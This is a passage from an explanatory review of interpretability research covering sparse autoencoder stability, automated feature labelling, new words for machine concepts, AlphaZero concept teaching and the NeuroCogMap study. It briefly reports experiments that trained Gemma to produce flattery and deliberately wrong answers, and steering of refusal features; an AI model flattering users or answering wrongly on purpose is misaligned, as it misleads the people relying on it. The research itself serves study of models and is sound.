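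Unstable entries matter less than their number suggests. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to compensate, but switching off the stable entries still degraded the rebuilt activations and the model's next-token predictions far more. Word fragments also appeared much more often in descriptions of unstable entries, while descriptions of stable entries more often concerned phrases, grammar and meaning.

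The directions of unstable entries also tended to lie in the same part of the activation space in every run. A classifier trained to recognize unstable entries by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that runs with different seeds often learn different directions within a shared subspace. They also used artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 others were confined to a single plane. Autoencoder entries for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

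In GPT-2, the shared subspace has many more dimensions than a plane. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable entries occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so knowing that a direction lies in this subspace does not narrow it down much. They say the toy result does not prove that every unstable entry arises this way, but it gives a plausible reason why a group of directions might be reproducible even when its individual members are not.

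Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled entries from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and trained briefly from that starting point. The new autoencoder captured almost as much variation as an ordinary one. This is the most encouraging result, because it shows that a largely repeatable dictionary can describe the layer nearly as well as an unrepeatable one. It does not show that the repeatable entries are correct. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it should recur from seed to seed, and an incorrect entry such as "starts with S, except in 'short'" could appear in every run.

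### Circles and curved surfaces

Some features may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others on a cluster of autoencoder entries in GPT-2. When these entries are used to reconstruct the activations for the days of the week, the results form a circle. A circle can represent that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, which a list of seven separate categories leaves out. If a network worked out "two days after Saturday" by moving around the circle, position in the week would explain its behaviour better than an entry for "Monday".

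An autoencoder can also represent a circle with different sets of directions, none more correct than the others. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle, and one dictionary has three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. It can rebuild any point exactly from the two nearest directions. Another dictionary, with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, does equally well and has the same average penalty. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 standard the dictionaries have no entry in common.

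As Gerasimov and colleagues summarize it, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues more generally that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of directions, so we should expect dictionaries trained with different seeds to differ. Curved surfaces add another difficulty. If a network represented colours on a curved surface, with hue varying one way and lightness another, a dictionary would have to cover the surface with patches. The boundaries between patches might come from the dictionary's size and seed and match no boundary in the network.

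One response is to treat a group of directions as the unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies block-sparse methods, which switch directions on and off in groups, to visual concepts. For the weekdays, the unit would be the plane that contains the circle, and the dictionary's choice of directions within that plane would no longer matter. Researchers would then have to label the whole plane, and "position in the week" describes it better than the name of any day.

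Factor analyses of brain data present the same choice among equally good decompositions, as in the earlier example with two brain regions, and researchers need an added assumption to narrow it. Sparse autoencoders have a built-in assumption that few entries should be active at once. This rules out many alternatives, but it does not settle which of the two dictionaries to use when the data cover a circle evenly.

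### Comparisons with simpler baselines

An entry that people can understand may not reflect anything the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. A common way to score an entry is to have a language model describe it, then check whether the description predicts which other texts activate it. Entries from the random network could get high scores. An untrained network still receives real text, so its activations differ between words, and the descriptions may pick up those differences.

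Stability distinguished the trained GPT-2 from the random network much better. In the trained network, a large group of entries remained stable across a wide range of similarity thresholds, while in the random network that group collapsed. Stable entries are therefore better evidence of what a network has learned than readable ones.

Sparse autoencoders can also be compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognize a category in the activations. Chanin and colleagues trained one to recognize the first letters of words and compared it with the most similar entry in each of the autoencoders published for Gemma 2 2B. No autoencoder did as well as the probe. Entries in sparser autoencoders tended to miss cases, and entries in less sparse ones tended to be active when they should not have been.

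The probe had an advantage because it was trained on the right answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept they want. But a probe can only look for categories that somebody has supplied. Hu and colleagues also point out that models encode some properties of language that their task does not require, so a probe can succeed using information that the network never uses. The search for unlabelled categories therefore still has a purpose, but the probe's better result shows that a category can be present and easy to read even when the dictionary has no accurate entry for it.

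Predictions of the network's behaviour are also far from complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a test of cross-layer transcoders, a related method that rebuilds the outputs of all a model's MLP blocks from learned dictionary entries. When researchers ran an 18-layer model on these rebuilt outputs alone, its most likely next token matched the original model's for only about half of the prompts. Researchers could match the original exactly on a given prompt by adding corrections and holding parts of the original computation fixed, but the corrections contain whatever the dictionary missed.

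### Decomposing the weights instead

*Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that an autoencoder may rebuild activations by a different algorithm from the one the model uses. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by starting with the network's weights, which determine its computations. It aims to write them as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Each piece would then be something the network does, such as recalling one kind of fact, whereas an autoencoder's entry is a pattern in the network's activations.

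This would be a better match for Anderson's notion of a working, but it does not remove the choice between decompositions. Take a layer that receives two numbers, for "cat" and "car", and passes both on unchanged. Its weights can be split in at least two ways:

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Here a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. On the first line, one piece handles cats and the other handles cars. This split is better if each picture contains a cat or a car but not both, because each picture then needs only one piece, whereas the split on the second line would need two. The second split is better if cats and cars always appear together at equal strength, because its first piece then handles every picture alone. The choice of pieces therefore depends not just on the weights but, as with sparse autoencoders, on the inputs and a preference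 for using few pieces.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard the entries as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and don't claim that they are the features the model truly uses. This defence works well for many purposes. Someone who wants to make a model stop discussing a topic needs entries that change that behaviour and little else. Once they have found and tested such entries, it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced different ones.

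The defence is much weaker when a conclusion depends on what the dictionary does not contain. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. Failing to find an entry for deception would be poor evidence of this, because a larger dictionary, or one trained with another seed, might have one. The category could also be spread across narrower entries, as "starts with S" was partly hidden in the entry for "short".

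A dictionary must also be more than useful to count as the network's ontology. If two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well but divide them differently, we need some other reason to prefer one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by retraining the language model together with its autoencoder, so that the dictionary's directions overlap less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this can give each activation a unique description. But that description applies to the retrained model, which has been altered to suit the dictionary.

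These tests are consistent with a more modest claim, that the entries that recur across seeds probably reflect distinctions the network has learned. Those entries carry most of what the autoencoder captures, and they largely disappear when the network is untrained. The other entries vary between seeds, but the subspace or circle they describe may be reproducible. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude from the work on unstable entries that an explanation may be stable at a higher level even when its individual components change.

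Leask and colleagues are not sure that canonical units exist, but some disagreements between dictionaries can be tested by experiment. For example, one dictionary might have "blue" and "square" while another has "blue square". A researcher could replace the "blue" direction with "red" in the activations for a blue square, and see whether later layers respond as they do to a real red square. If this worked for every colour and shape, including combinations that were rare in training, that would be evidence that the network has separate categories for colour and shape. If it failed for particular combinations, the network might treat those as categories of their own.

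## When a label fits a network component badly, is the method or the vocabulary at fault?

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of unnamed features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. When a label fits badly, the labelling method may have missed an ordinary description that would fit. Or the component may respond to something people have no word for, in which case a better method will not help unless the vocabulary also grows.

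### How a language model labels a component

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar procedure for sparse autoencoders:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each component is active.
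2. Show a language model, the describer, a sample of excerpts that activate the component. Their describer saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
3. Ask the describer what the excerpts have in common.
4. Give its description to a scoring model, which uses it to predict the component's activity in other excerpts, and compare the predictions with the real activity.

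One component was active on phrases such as "will return to" and "quickly circle back". The describer's label for it was prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often involving a return or reversal.

Bills and colleagues had the scoring model predict the activation strength at every token, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the real strengths. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model only predicts whether an excerpt activates the component. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some words highlighted and predicts whether the highlights mark where the component activates. A description that identifies the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

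Scoring feature labels can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring. Each test used 50 excerpts that activated the feature, across the range from weakest to strongest activation, and 50 that did not.

A label's score depends on which excerpts are used to test it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found much lower scores on random excerpts than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, although small random samples may underestimate how good a label is. Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts can also make a label look more accurate than it is, because activating excerpts are rare in real text. Suppose a scoring model using the label classifies 90% of each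 kind correctly, and the component is active in one excerpt in 10,000. In a million excerpts, the model would pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the component, along with 99,990 that do not, so only about one in 1,100 of its choices would be right.

### False positives, false negatives and causal effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that should have been among Bills and colleagues' best. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, putting them in the top 0.6% of all neurons.

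They looked for two kinds of error. A false positive is something the label covers that does not activate the neuron. To find these, they had another language model list words that fitted each label and put them in sentences. A false negative is something outside the label that activates the neuron, and they searched a large body of text for these. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

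On average, 64% of the things a label covered activated the neuron (precision), and the label covered 50% of the things that activated the neuron (recall). Combining the two gives an F1 score of 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50), or 0.56.

These labels scored high partly because the original test used only ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The test would almost always miss the mistake, even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years in its label.

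Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's behaviour. For example, if some neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such tests on tasks that depended on numbers, verbs, times or places, and compared three ways of choosing the neurons: by the score of a relevant label, by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the concept, and at random.

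Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it did somewhat better. Choosing them by their activity worked far better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. All the tasks used ordinary concepts such as "number" and "verb", so the vocabulary was good enough to identify something the model used, but the labelling method had attached the words to the wrong neurons.

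The choice of single neurons was also part of the problem. Even the groups chosen by activity contained hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

### Failures of method

A labelling method can fail because it has too few examples. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the entries in one dictionary of about 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B never activated in their sample of 10 million tokens. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never activated. A researcher who used only the first sample might wrongly conclude that thousands of entries had no describable meaning.

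Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and accurate for those examples but often failed for weaker ones. Sampling examples evenly from weak to strong covered more cases but sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

The describing model may also be too weak. Some components respond to patterns longer than 32 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues expected to describe these badly unless they used fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive model. Scoring models have weaknesses too. When Huang and colleagues checked the sentences that GPT-3.5 had helped to prepare, most of the mistakes concerned spelling, because the model has no direct access to the letters in a token. They therefore used a simple program to check labels about spelling.

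Some components are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one whose activating text had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. When they activated it, the model produced words associated with reputation. Reputation is an ordinary concept, so a method that examines only inputs can miss an ordinary name that fits a component.

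To score descriptions of this kind, they had the model write text with and without the intervention. If z is the description, the score is the average of

log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | ordinary text)

where a scoring model supplies the probabilities. If "words about reputation" seems four times as probable after reading the altered text, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. Researchers should compare interventions of equal strength, since a strong enough one can make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe.

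The tests and examples have therefore improved since the labels that Huang and colleagues examined were written. But detection scores are not directly comparable with their F1 of 0.56, because the excerpts and questions differ.

Better examples do not fix vague wording. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, and that "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could include or exclude question marks. They suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language. That would work well for "words starting with S" but less well for "flattery", because nobody knows how to define flattery in a few lines of code.

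### When does "A or B" describe a real category?

If no single word fits a component, a researcher can combine several with "and", "or" and "not". Some automated labels already do this, such as "verbs related to movement or running out of something" for one neuron in GPT-2 XL.

Combining labels nearly always improves the fit. Suppose 100 images activate a neuron, and 60 of them show cats, 30 show the fronts of cars and 10 show neither. Suppose also that every image of a cat or the front of a car activates it. The label "cat" then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.75. The label "cat or front of a car" raises the recall to 0.9 and the F1 score to 0.95.

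Some of these improvements will be luck. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts gives 499,500 labels of the form "A or B", so a search through them will probably find several that happen to fit a small sample. Testing on new examples removes most of these chance fits. But "cat or front of a car" would still fit new images well, whether or not the two belong together.

Some disjunctions describe real categories. In baseball, a strike can be a swing that misses or a good pitch that the batter lets pass. These look different, but they have the same consequence under the rules, so anyone following the game needs the category. Similarly, "A or B" is a real category for a network if later parts of the network treat A and B alike. Researchers could test this by raising the component's activity when A is present and when B is present, then comparing the effects. If the extra activity makes the network favour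 "cat" when the picture contains fur and "car" when it contains wheels, then "fur or wheels" describes two uses of a shared neuron, and the tests for a badly chosen part apply.

A list can also be a step towards a better description. Someone might have labelled the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku "sums, astronomical tables or journal references". The description "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" is shorter and predicts other places where the feature should be active.

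### New words for machine concepts

If no combination of existing terms works, researchers can coin a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should do this routinely, because human and machine concepts differ even where they seem to match. For instance, OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would guard against reification by reminding researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have not examined.

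Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language is sufficient because people can describe new things by combining familiar words. They accept that this may be possible for any concept, but think the descriptions would often be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a long description whenever they mentioned a house, and could not easily form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't show that existing vocabulary can't express the same concepts.

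Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary and training only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each training example contains a prompt with the new word, a preferred response and a rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The model's other weights do not change, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

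They tried this with three words in Google's Gemma:

- A word for ensuring a given length. Ordinary requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words failed on every test instruction, and many more responses met the limit with the new word.
- A word for diversity, which they tested by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma favours 5 and 7, so even after 100 guesses its average chance of having found a randomly chosen number was only about 20%. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten guesses. The new word made the guesses much more varied.
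- A word for what Gemma itself rates as good. Responses to requests for "extremely good" answers, using this word, got an average of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

The first two words teach the model a human concept, so they do not show that people lack words for the model's concepts. The third starts from the model's own preferences, but the difference in scores is modest. It also labels a pattern in Gemma's ratings that nobody has connected to a particular component.

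A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tests more directly whether ordinary language can replace a new word. The team trained new words for seven behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, then asked the model what each word meant. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a description, which the team put into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its default behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training data (100%).

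| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions in ordinary English worked nearly as well as the new words on average, while single words worked much worse. A researcher who allowed only one-word labels might therefore have blamed the vocabulary when the description was too short. But people could already name all seven behaviours, so the results do not show that ordinary English would work as well for an unfamiliar concept.

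A description can also produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to respond with a random word or string of characters. Following it produces wrong answers, but few people would define "wrong" that way.

When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a request reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from Google, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If a describer used "lack" in this sense and the scoring model interpreted it the same way, a label could score well and still mislead human readers. People therefore need to check automated scores.

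The follow-up also included a concept with no ordinary name: responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to Gemma's default answer. Gemma produced these 67% of the time when prompted with a new word and 28% when prompted with five examples. The new word came from training on a much larger set of examples, so this is not a fair comparison of vocabularies.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

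AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, so it might have concepts that chess players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

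AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The team compared the activations along the continuation it chose with those along worse ones. They then looked for candidate concepts, which were directions in which the chosen continuation scored higher at every step, and preferred directions that used few neurons. They also looked for directions in which it scored lower, since a plan may be meant to avoid something.

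They first tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept is useful, this training should help more than training on unrelated positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by checking whether the concept's direction could be rebuilt more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates.

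Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The team gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
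| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also simply have learned to look for stranger moves. This is less likely because they are already used to looking for unusual ideas, but a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have been a better control.

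It is also unclear whether the concepts need new words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a weakness in front of the opponent's king so that it can later give up its queen for a long-term advantage. Chess players have words for all of these ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. It goes against the usual principle of not trading a queen for less valuable pieces. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others based on the same concept. They add that any description in existing words will resemble existing concepts, even if the concept is new. Their study suggests that people can learn to apply a concept from examples before anyone has a good description of it.

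### The case for explanatory optimism

New words are of little use if people cannot understand the concepts they stand for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if it matters to a model's computation but people could never understand it, however good the explanation. The strong version of their principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, as long as its knowledge is within a certain class of complexity. The weak version makes the same claim about most of what is important.

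Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this principle with a result in computing, that a universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people can likewise understand any other intelligence in the same class of complexity, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. The analogy is incomplete, because someone could carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding why it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They also don't define the class, so a concept that nobody could understand might be placed outside it.

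Chess provides some evidence for optimism. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. In the 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's additional knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". But their method selected concepts that another program could learn quickly, so it would tend to leave out alien ones. Many of the rejected candidates may have been useless or already familiar, so we can't tell from the study how many were alien.

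A machine can surpass people at a task by searching further or remembering more, without using any unfamiliar concept. It is therefore also uncertain whether the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, as Hewitt and colleagues predict in the position paper.

An optimist could believe that people can understand every important concept in a model and still think that they must learn new terms to do so, as students of any science do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its reader already has.

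### A test for the source of the misfit

Researchers can look for the source of a bad fit by improving one thing at a time. They would start by giving the describer more examples, including excerpts that activate the component weakly and similar ones that don't activate it. Next, they would use a stronger describer and allow it to write long descriptions and lists. They would introduce a new term only after these steps, and define it by examples instead of a description.

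The table illustrates this with invented results for four components whose labels all start with an F1 score of 0.55 on held-out text. In the intervention test, a scoring model is given two texts and must pick the one the network generated while the component's activity was raised, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with original label | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
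| F1 with better examples | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| F1 with a stronger describer too | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 with a new term | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Intervention test, best description | 84% | 83% | 58% | 58% |
| Intervention test, new term | 85% | 84% | 82% | 58% |

The labels for components A and B failed because of the method, since A had poor examples and B had a weak describer. Only component C is evidence that the vocabulary was at fault, because the new term improves predictions of both the component's activity and its effects. For component D, the new term helps the scoring model recognize what activates the component but not what the component does, so the examples may have captured a pattern that the network does not use.

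The last step needs a control, because a set of examples contains more information than a phrase. Researchers could repeat the procedure on a component that has a good ordinary label, such as "days of the week", but give the describer too little information to find it. If a term defined by examples improved the result as much for this component as for component C, the improvement for C might come from the extra information rather than from filling a gap in the vocabulary. The scoring model must also be able to learn from examples. When Hewitt and colleagues defined concepts with ten examples in a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them quite well, but Gemma 3 4B did far worse.

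A new term could also succeed because the scoring model has learned a list of separate categories under one name. For example, a term defined by examples of cats and car fronts would predict the cat-and-car neuron's activity very well. Researchers should therefore rule out the possibility that they chose the wrong part of the network to label before they conclude that the network has a category of its own.

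Even for component C, the result depends on who or what writes the description. A better model, or a person with the right expertise, might find an ordinary phrase that does as well as the new term, which would mean the method was at fault and not the vocabulary. Until then, researchers can test the new term as Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero's concepts, by showing people some of the defining examples and checking whether they apply the term correctly to new cases.

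## Do human mental categories suit the parts of a language model?

Researchers can describe a language model's components with the terms they already use for human abilities, such as reasoning, attention and judgment, instead of coining new ones. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. Their method, NeuroCogMap, follows the example of brain mapping by dividing a model into groups of features, naming the groups and linking them to capabilities.

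### How NeuroCogMap labels a model

The procedure has six steps:

1. The team searched 5,683 conference papers on language models for the abilities they discussed and merged the terms into a list of 45 capabilities. They took the datasets for testing each capability from the same papers.
2. They ran the models on these datasets and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active in each sentence of an answer.
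3. They grouped features that were active in similar sentences, with a small penalty for combining features from distant layers. They call the groups parcels, after the regions in a brain atlas.
4. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, named and described each group after seeing its keywords, the datasets that activated it and up to 50 examples.
5. They scored the link between each group and each capability. Half of the score came from the group's activity on the capability's datasets and the effect of changing that activity. The other half came from how closely the group's description resembled the capability's definition.
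6. They arranged the capabilities in four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application.

Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning objectives by complexity, inspired NeuroCogMap's four levels. The order is partly a matter of choice, since Bloom put applying knowledge below analysing it, while NeuroCogMap puts application at the top. The list of capabilities comes from papers on AI, so not all of them are human mental categories. It includes judgment and attention, but also zero-shot learning, which means doing a task without first seeing examples of it.

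For Gemma 2 2B, the team compared maps with between 10 and 300 groups and chose 270, which had the highest value of

0.4 × clustering quality + 0.3 × description quality + 0.3 × (1 − redundancy of descriptions)

A language model judged the descriptions, so 60% of the score depends on how well the groups can be put into words. That is sensible for choosing a readable map, and Sun and colleagues say they used the ratings only for that. But it means 270 is not a count of the parts of the model being studied.

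The grouping also leaves out some features that matter for neural reuse. The team removed features that were active in fewer than 3% of sentences in the Gemma models, and in Gemma 2 2B they kept only the more selective half of the rest. The second filter would tend to remove broadly active features, which are good candidates for operations with many uses. Each remaining feature could belong to only one group.

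### Testing the groups

The table gives results for the two larger models.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of groups | 270 | 240 |
| Similarity of texts that activate the same group | 0.551 | 0.628 |
| Similarity of texts that activate different groups | 0.421 | 0.434 |
| Correlation between predicted and real activity | 0.210 | 0.270 |
| The same correlation for the best alternative method | 0.150 | 0.170 |
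| Change in log probability of the right answer when a linked group is suppressed | −0.110 | −1.082 |
| The same change for an unrelated group | −0.034 | −0.172 |

To test stability, the team regrouped the features of Gemma 2 2B under 16 combinations of settings. The average overlap was 0.786 on the measure Li and Subramani used for circuits, but a fifth of the comparisons varied only how long the clustering program ran, which had almost no effect. Between runs that kept different amounts of detail about the features' activity, the average was 0.733 and the lowest value 0.642. Two groups of equal size with an overlap of 0.642 share about 78% of their features, far more than chance. However, every comparison used the same sparse autoencoders and datasets. Since autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different features, a stricter test would start from a different set of features.

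In the prediction test, GPT-OSS-20B used the group descriptions to predict which groups would be active on examples from 40 new datasets. It did better with NeuroCogMap's descriptions than with descriptions of random groups or of neurons. The descriptions therefore contain some information, but not much, because a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in activity.

The effects of suppressing groups were clearer, at least in Llama. Suppressing a group strongly linked to a capability reduced the probability of a typical token in the right answer to about 34% of its usual value, compared with 84% for an unrelated group. In Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 90% and 97%. Some of this difference results from the method, because the team chose the links based on the effects of such interventions. The reverse test, which perturbed capabilities instead of groups, gave less consistent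 results. Three of its six comparisons in these two models were not statistically significant.

The team also paired groups with similar descriptions from different models. The descriptions of paired groups agreed more often than those of random pairs, which is unsurprising given how the team chose the pairs. Activity in one group also predicted activity in its partner on new examples, much better than it did for random pairs. This result is stronger evidence, and it suggests that different models have groups that respond to similar texts.

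### What do the names add?

If we replaced the names of the 270 groups with numbers, the results that did not change would support the groups but not their names.

For one such result, the team compared Gemma 2 2B's activity when it refused harmful requests with its activity when it complied. They then strengthened the three groups most associated with refusal and suppressed the three most associated with compliance. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. The procedure never used the groups' names. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so researchers would also need to check that it still answered harmless requests.

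Sun and colleagues rely on the groups' names to explain why refusals fail. A group called "Legal-Moral Evaluation" was more active when the model refused, and one called "Concrete Action Processing" was more active when it complied. They conclude that control gives way to carrying out a procedure. But they measured activity during the answer, and a refusal is likely to mention laws and harm, while a compliant answer gives instructions. The groups' activity may reflect these words rather than any evaluation. Measuring it before the answer begins would help separate the two explanations.

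Another group, "Country Identification", illustrates the risk of reverse inference. It was more active when Gemma 2 2B answered falsely on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but more active when the model answered truthfully on NQ-Open, which has plain factual questions. The difference was about as large in both cases. Sun and colleagues infer two forms of hallucination, one in which the model doesn't check what it retrieves and one in which it doesn't coordinate the retrieval. They may be right, but the group's activity means little unless we know what kind of question the model was answering.

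The capability names are harder to test because the team chose the datasets by capability. Suppose the papers listed word puzzles that really tested vocabulary under "causal reasoning". Groups active on the puzzles would be linked to causal reasoning, and suppressing them would make the model worse at the puzzles, as the link predicted. This is the reification objection again, since data sorted by a category would appear to confirm it. A stronger test would link groups to a capability using some of its datasets, then check the links on datasets that look quite different. Researchers could also compare the 45 capabilities with a rival list.

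The evidence for the four levels has similar limits. Each group's description resembled the description of its own level more than those of other levels, but the wording of the groups' descriptions had already helped link the groups to capabilities. A separate experiment trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Models that practised looking up single facts became better at two-step questions than models that spent the same amount of extra training on two-step questions. Some simple skills therefore help with more complex ones, but this experiment didn't use the 270 groups and covered only a few kinds of retrieval and reasoning.

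The strongest evidence for the levels comes from the connections between groups, which the team estimated from the directions of the features. In Gemma 2 2B, groups linked to perception had strong connections to about 63 other groups on average, compared with 35 for groups linked to application. We would expect this if perception groups supply many later operations. The finding supports a difference between the levels, though "perception" may not be the best name for what the well-connected groups do.

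Sun and colleagues also used the groups' activity to predict fMRI responses in people listening to stories, with a correlation of 0.407, compared with 0.367 for the best alternative. This result doesn't depend on the names either. They then found that the groups that best predicted a brain region tended to have descriptions resembling the mental terms associated with that region in published studies. But those terms come from the cognitive ontology that Price, Friston and Anderson criticized, so a match does not show that the terms suit either the brain or the model.

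### Deriving capabilities from test scores

Researchers can avoid starting with a list of capabilities by deriving one from test scores. In factor analysis, they assume that a model's score on each benchmark depends on a few shared factors:

score = Σ (loading of the benchmark on a factor) × (model's level on that factor) + a part specific to the benchmark

If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, the two benchmarks will probably load on the same factor. Researchers then name each factor after the benchmarks that load on it most strongly.

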